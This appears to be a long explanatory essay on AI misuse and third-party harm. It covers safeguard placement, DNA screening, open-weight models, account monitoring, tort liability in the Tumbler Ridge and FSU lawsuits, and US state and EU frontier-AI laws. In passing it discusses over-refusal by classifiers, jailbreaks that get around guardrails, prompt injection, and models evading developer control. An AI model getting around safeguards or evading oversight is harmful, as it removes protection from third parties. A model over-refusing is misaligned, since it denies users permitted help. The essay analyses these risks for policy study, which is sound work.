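Biology has a physical bottleneck that most computer crime lacks. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want it. If something looks wrong, its staff can ask questions or refuse to make the DNA.

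In the invented weapon case, the total expected harm is $30 million a year, of which the model adds $20 million. Suppose that either of these safeguards works half the time:

| Safeguard | Harm prevented per year |
| --- | --- |
| A filter that removes half of the help the model gives | $10 million |
| A screen that stops half of the attacks that would have succeeded | $15 million |

The screen prevents more harm because it also stops people who never used the model. A developer that counts only the harm its own model adds would overlook this benefit and might turn down a request to help pay for better screening.

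Screening burdens honest biologists, who may wait longer for orders or have to explain their work. One supplier that doesn't screen can weaken the protection the others provide, and a laboratory that can make its own DNA may not need to order any. A team should find out what suppliers actually do before relying on them. Screening also does nothing to stop chemical weapons or threatening messages, which don't require DNA.

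### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses two of the four places to put a safeguard. It has no accounts to monitor and can't withdraw access, and users can retrain their copies not to refuse requests. A company that hosts the model for others may have accounts to monitor, but there are none when someone runs it at home.

The developer therefore makes its most important decision before publishing the model. After that, protection must come mostly from the victims' defences and from bottlenecks. If every attacker in the example switches to a downloaded model of equal ability, the filter on the closed model prevents no harm, but the DNA screen still prevents $15 million of harm a year.

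Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed ones are useful. Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw in January, and an open one can do the same by July. Filters and account checks then keep the skill from most attackers for six months. The delay is more useful if defenders repair more flaws in the meantime, which is the best argument for giving them early access to the closed model.

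A team has to estimate the delay separately for each threat. An open model may trail the best closed ones on a general test but match them at the one task an attacker needs. There is no delay for threatening messages, since models that people have already downloaded can write them.

The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. They have a point where an open model can already do the blocked task, because the filter then slows down only the people who obey the rules. Where only the closed model can do the task, loosening the filter could help attackers as well. The developer can check which case applies by testing open models on the blocked tasks, much as Anthropic tested other companies' models after the Fable 5 suspension.

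### Customers as suspects

Account monitoring means that a company stores what its customers type and its staff sometimes read it. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and crimes committed against them. A woman asking how to hide from a violent former partner may use many of the same words as the man trying to find her, so a system meant to detect stalkers could flag their victims.

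When abusers are rare, banning every account a detector flags can punish mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusers, and a detector catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 abusers and about 10,000 honest customers, so more than nine out of ten flagged people will have done nothing wrong.

The stored conversations are also an asset in the traditional sense. A thief who copies them harms both the customers and the company, and the theft is possible only because the company kept them to protect third parties.

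The argument for monitoring users is that third parties have no other protection at this stage. The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked couldn't consent to the risk or complain before the attack, and no single request revealed what the group was doing. A customer can at least read the terms and choose another service, though that choice matters less if every good service monitors its users.

Both sides have a case, and the answer should depend on what the model can do. Keeping weeks of records from a travel assistant would protect hardly anyone. Keeping them is easier to justify when an account can be used to carry out 34 of 50 hacking exercises without being blocked. A person, who can see more context than the detector, should also review a flagged account before it is banned.

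Anthropic's verification programme roughly follows this principle, since customers must generally allow data retention in return for looser filters. Anthropic planned a system for autumn 2026 that would still check for misuse but let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak by default, and GPT-6 Cyber projects that have it must go through a separate safety process. These arrangements are mainly for organisations. An individual with an ordinary subscription has less power to negotiate and may have more to lose if someone reads the conversation.

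### Assigning the four threats

A team can choose a place for each threat by following it from the first request to the moment someone is hurt:

1. List the points where someone could interrupt it, including those outside the company.
2. Cross out any point where nobody could tell the attack from ordinary activity, or where the warning would come too late.
3. Among the remaining points, choose the one that prevents the most harm for the burden it puts on honest people. Add another if the first is likely to fail.
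4. Write down what still gets past, and who could do something about it.

Applied to the table of parties, this gives:

| Threat | Where to put the main safeguard | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen account credentials | The account: physical security keys, spending limits and alerts for unusual use | A thief who behaves like the customer, and whatever he makes before anyone notices |
| Prompt injection against a user | The deployer's product: limits on what the assistant can do without asking | A user who approves a request without reading it |
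| Weapons instructions elicited by a user | The model's filters, backed by account monitoring and, for biology, DNA screening | Downloaded models, and weapons whose materials nobody screens |
| Abusive text aimed at a named person | The website or messaging service that delivers it, with a filter on the model for open threats | A message that is frightening only to the person who receives it |

The third row needs several safeguards because a failure could kill many people and each safeguard misses something the others may catch. Safeguards for the fourth row depend most on people outside the developer's control. For example, if a man writes to a woman from five new accounts after she blocks him, the messaging service can see that he is doing so even if every message is polite, while the developer can see only that he asked for help with a friendly note.

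The woman receiving the abuse can block the sender again, but that leaves the work to the person he is frightening. The developer could reduce that work by giving messaging services a contact who answers reports. A service that finds a stream of generated abuse could then ask the developer to close the account used to generate it. This won't help if he writes the next message himself or uses a model on his own laptop, so the threat model's entry for the remaining gap should name the messaging service as well as the developer.

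## Who pays after a third party is harmed

If the man's messages get past every safeguard and reach the woman, she can sue for damages. He is the obvious person to sue, but he may have no money, and in some of the worst cases linked to chatbots the attacker also killed himself. Victims and their families have therefore begun to sue developers.

In the United States, injured third parties mostly use tort law, which lets them claim compensation from someone with whom they have no contract. This suits them well because they never agreed to the terms that usually limit what a user can claim from the developer. The details vary by state.

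### What a stranger has to prove

A victim who sues the developer usually claims negligence. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that the developer was careless, that this carelessness caused her harm, and that the link between the two was close enough to make the developer responsible.

Companies generally have a duty to take reasonable care that their own conduct doesn't physically injure people, including strangers. They usually have no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. The result can therefore depend on how the victim describes the developer's part. If she says the model helped plan the attack, she is complaining about something the developer's own system did, but if she says the developer saw the danger and told nobody, she will need an exception to the rule that companies usually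 have no duty to protect strangers.

Courts are more cautious about negligence claims when nobody is physically hurt. Someone who was frightened by threats or lost her savings to a scammer will usually find it harder to win such a claim than someone who was shot. The developer may therefore bear a very small share of the harm from harassment and fraud.

To decide whether a company was careless, courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm times the loss L:

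B < P × L.

In Hand's test, L includes the losses of strangers. The developer that ignored outsiders in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example was careless by this test, because it saved $900,000 by leaving out safeguards that would have reduced everyone's expected losses by $9 million. A court will rarely have figures this good, and will also look at what other developers do. But a whole industry can be careless, so matching competitors isn't a complete defence.

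### Harm that the model only made more likely

The victim must also show that she would probably have escaped harm if the developer had been careful. This resembles the comparison used to estimate marginal risk, except that a civil court normally gives a yes-or-no answer. She can recover her whole loss if the chance that carelessness caused the harm is above 50%, and nothing if it is below.

The two invented threats from the estimate of added harm show how much this can matter. Suppose that a careful developer would have prevented all the added harm, and that the victims have only these statistics to rely on:

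| | Fraud | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks per year without the model | 200 | 0.001 |
| Successful attacks per year with the model | 260 | 0.003 |
| Chance that the model made the difference in a given attack | 23% | 67% |
| Harm the model adds per year | $300,000 | $20 million |
| Expected compensation per year | $0 | $30 million |

The fraud victims all lose their claims, although the model adds $300,000 of harm a year. Because every weapon victim wins, the developer pays for some attacks that would have happened without the model, at least until its money runs out.

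An individual victim may still be able to prove her case, whatever the averages are, if a conversation log shows that the fraudster had given up before the model solved his problem, but she first has to learn that the log exists.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain

A shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer isn't responsible if he later stabs someone. His crime is a separate cause, and the shop had no reason to expect it. The shop may be responsible if he tells the seller he wants the knife to kill his wife.

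Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law, another person's crime doesn't release a defendant from responsibility if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless.

Qi and colleagues compare a company that had no guardrails with one that followed best practice but whose users bypassed its guardrails with a jailbreak. They say the first could be liable, with caveats, but suggest that in the second case the jailbreak might sever the causal link between the company and the harm.

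That is possible, but the rule on foreseeable crimes counts against it. Developers build guardrails against weapons instructions because some users want weapons, and they pay people to look for ways around them. A developer that does this can hardly call a jailbreak unforeseeable. The bypass seems more relevant to whether the developer was careful. If it tested the guardrail properly and fixed known weaknesses, it may have met its duty even though someone bypassed the guardrail.

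Qi and colleagues also note that a developer can point to the lack of any settled best practice against such attacks. That argument has weakened since they wrote in 2024, because some leading developers now use classifiers, account monitoring and bounty programmes, giving a victim more to compare with a careless developer's practices.

### Product, service or speech

A victim can also claim that the model was a defective product. She then doesn't always have to prove carelessness, though if she claims the design was faulty, she often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Both buyers and bystanders can bring such a claim.

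Misuse is a traditional defence to such claims, but it generally fails if the manufacturer should have foreseen the misuse. OpenAI has used the defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user who killed himself. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, among other things. The argument is harder to use against a third party, who didn't use the product.

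Developers also dispute that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a changing online service, not a fixed, tangible thing. Some older case law supports that view. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a 1984 California tax case in which the court treated software delivered on punch cards as part of a service because the customer was really paying for services. But the court's reason for making that distinction in a tax case has little to do with who should pay for an injury.

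The other objection is that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims against the makers of games and films that a boy had played and watched before shooting classmates in Kentucky. The court found the shooting too hard to foresee and declined to treat the ideas and images in the games as products.

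Unlike a game maker, which sells the same game to everyone and doesn't hear the player's plans, a chatbot composes its answer for one person, who may have just described what he intends to do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenage user's suicide, a federal judge in Florida wasn't ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. Her ruling, which doesn't bind other courts, let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

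### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account and that staff had then reviewed it. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but didn't tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, despite having a system to catch banned users who return.

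The plaintiffs allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). They also claim that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Newer suits allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that political or public relations factors played any part (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

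OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had considered alerting the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not reporting the account. His apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to report it.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes the first federal suits against OpenAI, which victims and families filed in San Francisco in April 2026 with claims that included negligence and product liability. Thirty more suits followed around the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the company for leaving mediation. There are now 41 suits, and the plaintiffs include the provincial government and the school district.

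OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It argues that the police, the mental-health providers and much of the evidence about causes are there, beyond the reach of a California court's orders (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

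How much OpenAI pays could depend on where the claims are heard. The individual plaintiffs argue that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs. If so, a developer estimating its share of the cost of harm to third parties would get very different figures for the same deaths depending on the court's location.

On 18 November OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss all the suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. The free speech argument is a more natural response to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter than to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since staying silent isn't obviously an exercise of free speech. The argument about duty is more natural against the second claim, since a company whose product encouraged an attack isn't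 merely a bystander.

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear the motion about location on 17 December. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths.

### A duty to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, bases part of his argument on a California rule for psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten.

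Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a court should extend the reasoning to a company that reads conversations for signs of violence.

A stronger objection is that the victim can be hard to identify. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages in the account mentioned the school. If so, even a therapist might not have been liable. But under OpenAI's revised criteria, the danger can be serious enough to report even if a user never discusses the target, means or timing. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police.

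The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report would probably have prevented the shooting about eight months later. OpenAI says that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. That could mean the danger had faded or that the shooter had stopped discussing it. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed.

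A broad duty to report would also harm people. A developer afraid of lawsuits might report everyone its detector flagged. If the detector were like the hypothetical one described earlier, the police would visit thousands of innocent people. A reasonable duty would probably cover only a serious danger that a trained reviewer had confirmed, which is close to what OpenAI says it was trying to do.

In another suit, the person at risk is easier to identify. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a complaint by someone who says that a ChatGPT user harassed and threatened them. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's safety systems once deactivated the user's account, but that the company later left him free to continue. Police arrested him in January 2026, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. If the allegations are true, this case is closer to *Tarasoff* than the school shooting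 case is.

### Florida State University and the Adams estate

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the accused shooter. She alleges that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with him or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. Her allegation focuses more on the model's design than on a decision by OpenAI's staff.

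OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Families and survivors have since amended several suits, and OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

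The third case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court, which later consolidated the case with a dozen others. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

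OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's, and he refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the son's. He decided only whether the two cases could run at once, so OpenAI's liability in either remains open. But under his reasoning, a design could be defective towards a third party for different reasons than towards the user.

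The plaintiffs say that the model helped create the wish to do harm, which doesn't fit the usual definition of misuse. If they can prove it, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the killer's act was a separate cause of the death. A threat model that lists only users who arrive with a harmful goal would omit the harm to Adams.

James Gates's suit shows how uncertain the facts can be. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case, citing insufficient evidence. A civil court needs less proof than a criminal one, but Gates still has to prove what happened and that ChatGPT contributed to it.

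### Paying without being careless

Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that developers should pay for some harms even if they were careful. Courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A company that damages a neighbour's house by blasting must pay however carefully it handled the explosives.

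In the Gordon-Loeb example, a developer that spends $990,000 on safeguards has taken reasonable care. The remaining $990,000 of expected harm each year falls on outsiders under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. The best amount to spend on safeguards is the same either way, but the decision to release the model may change. If the developer would earn $500,000 a year from the release after paying for safeguards, it would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability.

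Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to work out the right level of care, which is difficult when even the developer doesn't know how well its safeguards work.

Misuse fits awkwardly with Weil's approach under existing law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* describes an abnormally dangerous activity as one that isn't in common use and stays highly risky "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Someone who asks a chatbot for weapons instructions isn't taking reasonable care, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A court could extend the doctrine, or a legislature could write a new rule, but a judge who applied the current doctrine might well find that it doesn't cover misuse.

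Weil also proposes letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer was risking a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Courts could award these damages without proof of malice or recklessness.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay only $100 billion. If 900 smaller accidents of the same kind occur on average for each disaster, adding $1 billion to the damages for each accident would cover the remaining $900 billion. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster.

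Weil has identified a real gap, but the sums in his remedy depend on how many small accidents there are for each disaster. Courts are poorly placed to estimate that ratio because nobody can observe it for a disaster that has never occurred. The awards could also exceed constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If each small accident caused $10 million of harm, the extra $1 billion would be 100 times the compensation.

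### The party who could prevent it most cheaply

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do so. Under this principle, the developer of a misused language model isn't always the one who should pay.

The man who made the threats could have avoided the harm most cheaply. If he can't pay, the messaging service may be the next party to charge. If the service could prevent each such case for $50 and the developer could do so only for $5,000, charging the developer would put the pressure to prevent harm on the wrong party. For a weapon, the next party to charge after the attacker may be the developer or, if the attacker had to order DNA, the supplier.

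The principle also explains why the victim shouldn't bear the loss. She could change her phone number or move house, but that would burden her far more than a filter burdens anyone else, and she often has no warning.

Courts can divide responsibility among several parties, though not always in the proportions Calabresi would choose. In California, for example, each defendant can be liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of other losses, such as grief. Suppose a family has $2 million of economic losses and $8 million of other losses, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the developer and 90% to a dead attacker with no assets. The developer could owe the full $2 million for economic losses and $800,000 for the other losses. The family would probably never collect the remaining $7.2 million.

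### The case for limits

Supporters of limits on liability can point out that a developer pays for harms but doesn't receive all the benefits of its model. A developer that had to compensate every victim, but not every user it wrongly refused, would be too cautious. In the earlier example, a classifier with a 0.38% refusal rate cost users $69 million a year and prevented at most $20 million of harm. If those users didn't leave, the developer might still install the classifier to avoid lawsuits. Small developers and those that publish their models' weights might stop releasing models, because one verdict could bankrupt them.

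This is a good argument for limiting damages to the harm the model added, and for rejecting claims based on ordinary answers to ordinary questions. It is a weaker argument for a general shield from liability, because a cap on damages leaves the loss with the victim, who had no part in the decision to release the model and usually can't insure against it.

Some proposals would protect developers from liability only if they follow specified safety practices. The Illinois bill SB 3444 sought to limit liability for mass harm from frontier models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 before backing away. Whether such protection is fair depends mostly on how demanding the practices are and who checks them.

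### Fear of keeping records

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe how liability could make models less safe. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks, because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer may prefer to leave a report of a jailbreak unanswered, because once it acknowledges the report, it can no longer say that it didn't know about the jailbreak.

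The concern also applies to monitoring. OpenAI faces a claim that it ignored a warning, in part because it had a system that produced the warning. If courts held developers responsible only for dangers they had noticed, a developer that never looked for dangers would be less likely to be held liable than one that did.

The most important reply is that ignorance isn't a reliable defence. In a negligence case, a court can consider what a reasonable developer would have known, as well as what this developer knew. A developer that ignores emails to its own address for safety reports may look careless for that reason alone. The researcher will also have a copy of the email, which can show that the report was sent.

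Records can help the defence too. OpenAI is relying on its own data when it says that use of the account fell and that the messages never mentioned the school. Without that data, it could answer the plaintiffs' claims only with its staff's recollections.

Companies that improve also have some legal protection. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. The rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury. This could matter in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had recently banned.

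None of these replies removes the fear completely. A company can lose a case because of a memo recording that engineers knew of a flaw and postponed the repair, and its lawyers will know this. Strict liability would reduce the problem, because a victim who doesn't have to prove carelessness gains less from such a memo. A rule that kept good-faith safety reviews from being used in court would also reduce it, but would hide evidence from people with legitimate claims.

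### What to write down

For a threat modeller, the most useful records are those made before anyone knows how the case will end:

| Record | Why it matters after someone is harmed |
| --- | --- |
| Who could be hurt by each threat, including people who never use the model | It shows which dangers the team foresaw, and makes an omitted victim easier to notice while there is still time |
| The safeguards considered, with their cost and the harm they would prevent for everyone | A court can compare the burden of a precaution with the loss it would have avoided |
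| Tests of what attackers could do without the model, with dates | They help to separate the harm the model added from harm that would have happened anyway |
| Each reported jailbreak: when it arrived, who graded it, why, and when the repair was finished | They show whether the developer responded in a reasonable time |
| Each decision on whether to contact the police or a possible victim, including any disagreement among reviewers | Nobody has to reconstruct the reasons from memory months later |
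| What the developer told deployers about known dangers | It helps a court to decide which company could have acted |

The team should record facts and reasons, and leave legal conclusions to its lawyers. A note such as "Two reviewers recommended a referral; the manager declined because the messages named no target" is more useful than "we are exposed here". If the team later changes its threshold for contacting the police, it should record whether anyone reviewed the cases that fell just below the old one.

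The company also needs a fixed rule for deleting conversations, because keeping everything would put users' privacy at risk. Once a lawsuit is likely, the company has to suspend that rule for the relevant records, because a court can penalise it for destroying evidence. Others may want the records too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with its products, and OpenAI is contesting the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The threat model should therefore name someone who can find these records, stop their deletion and decide who may see them.

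## Duties that statutes impose before harm occurs

A lawsuit starts after the harm, too late to help anyone the attacker has killed, but a statute can require precautions in advance. Someone writing a threat model can check whose harm each such law counts, how much harm there has to be, what the developer must do beforehand, and who can enforce the law.

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A third law, Illinois's SB 315, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach.

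| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Whose harm counts** | Anyone's | Anyone's | Anyone's | The public's, including harm to fundamental rights |
| **Threshold of harm** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | The same | The same | No number, but the harm must be able to spread at scale |
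| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 training operations; the main duties need over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | The same | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test |
| **Duties beforehand** | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft |
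| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks.

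### More than 50 people in a single incident

The three state laws treat strangers as potential victims. Their definitions refer to "people" and "property" and don't require the victim to be a customer. They also don't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage, though an owner would consider it one of the most serious losses.

Similarly, these laws require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer could lose its most valuable asset and have nothing to report under these laws until the thief, or someone else who obtained the weights, hurt somebody.

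But the number of victims isn't enough. The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

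Only the weapons clause clearly covers misuse. If a criminal directs a model through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition because a human directed it. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people supervised a model that did most of the work, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that supervision was "meaningful".

The laws also contain a test of marginal risk. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which the laws define as a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer therefore can't disregard a risk just because a rival's foundation model provides the same information. This makes the test close to the fixed baseline that prevents the "boiling frog" problem.

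The exception covers information, which is only part of what a model provides. A textbook may explain a laboratory method, but it can't suggest why a particular novice's experiment failed. A developer that wants to rely on the exception therefore needs a test like the trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared people using models with people using the internet alone. Even then, the laws don't specify how much extra help makes a contribution "material".

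### Frameworks, reports and audits

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

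SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require any particular safeguard. It penalises developers for breaking their own promises, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Publication partly offsets this, because competitors, journalists and legislators can compare the frameworks.

The fines may be too small to change a developer's decision. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a developer that ignored outsiders' losses was $810,000 better off without the extra safeguards. If its framework had promised those safeguards, a $1 million fine would remove the advantage only if the chance of paying it were above 81%. For a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, where the fine can reach $3 million, a 27% chance would be enough. The attorney general could also seek fines for several violations, and the bad publicity might cost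 more than the fine.

Smaller companies that train a model above the computing threshold must also publish basic information and report critical incidents. But the penalty sections of all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident doesn't face these fines.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the authorities. These protections matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who can see the harm coming. But they depend on the laws' definition of catastrophe, so they wouldn't cover a reviewer who reports only that one user seems about to attack one woman. That reviewer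 would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars fees that depend on the result. It also requires the developer to show the auditor unredacted documents and to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

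An outside audit is an improvement on letting each developer judge itself, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the statute, so a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework.

Victims can't sue under any of these three laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no private right of action. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, reports the same of Illinois's law as signed, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fine. The laws leave existing rights to sue in place, so an injured person could still bring a negligence claim and try to use a broken promise in the developer's framework as evidence.

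Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state. In all three states, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for serious harm that the most capable general-purpose models could spread widely. The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or minimum loss in euros. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

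Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Requiring developers to act on the danger goes further than requiring them to publish a plan and follow it. The possible fines are also much larger, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category applies even when a criminal directs the model at every step. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

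The EU's incident-reporting rules are the most useful to an individual victim, because a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, a developer has ten days to report a death in which its model was involved, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A few events show how far the two approaches differ:

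| Event | A catastrophic risk or critical incident under the state laws? | A serious incident under the EU Code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user gets expert-level help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage | Probably not | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights and injures nobody | No | Probably, as a serious security breach |
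| A user gets help planning a shooting that kills eight people | No | Yes |
| A man sends his former partner threats that a model wrote | No | Only if they seriously harm her health or breach her fundamental rights |

In the EU too, the duty to prevent harm is narrower than the duty to report it, because it covers only systemic risks, which must be capable of spreading at scale. A developer might have to report what happened to the woman even though it had no specific duty under these rules to prevent it.

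### The case for a high threshold

Many small harms don't count as a catastrophe under the state laws, because the damage must come from a single incident. If fraudsters used a model to take $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the victims would lose $1.5 billion in total. But each fraud would probably count as a separate incident, and the scheme wouldn't qualify anyway because the fraudsters would be supervising the model.

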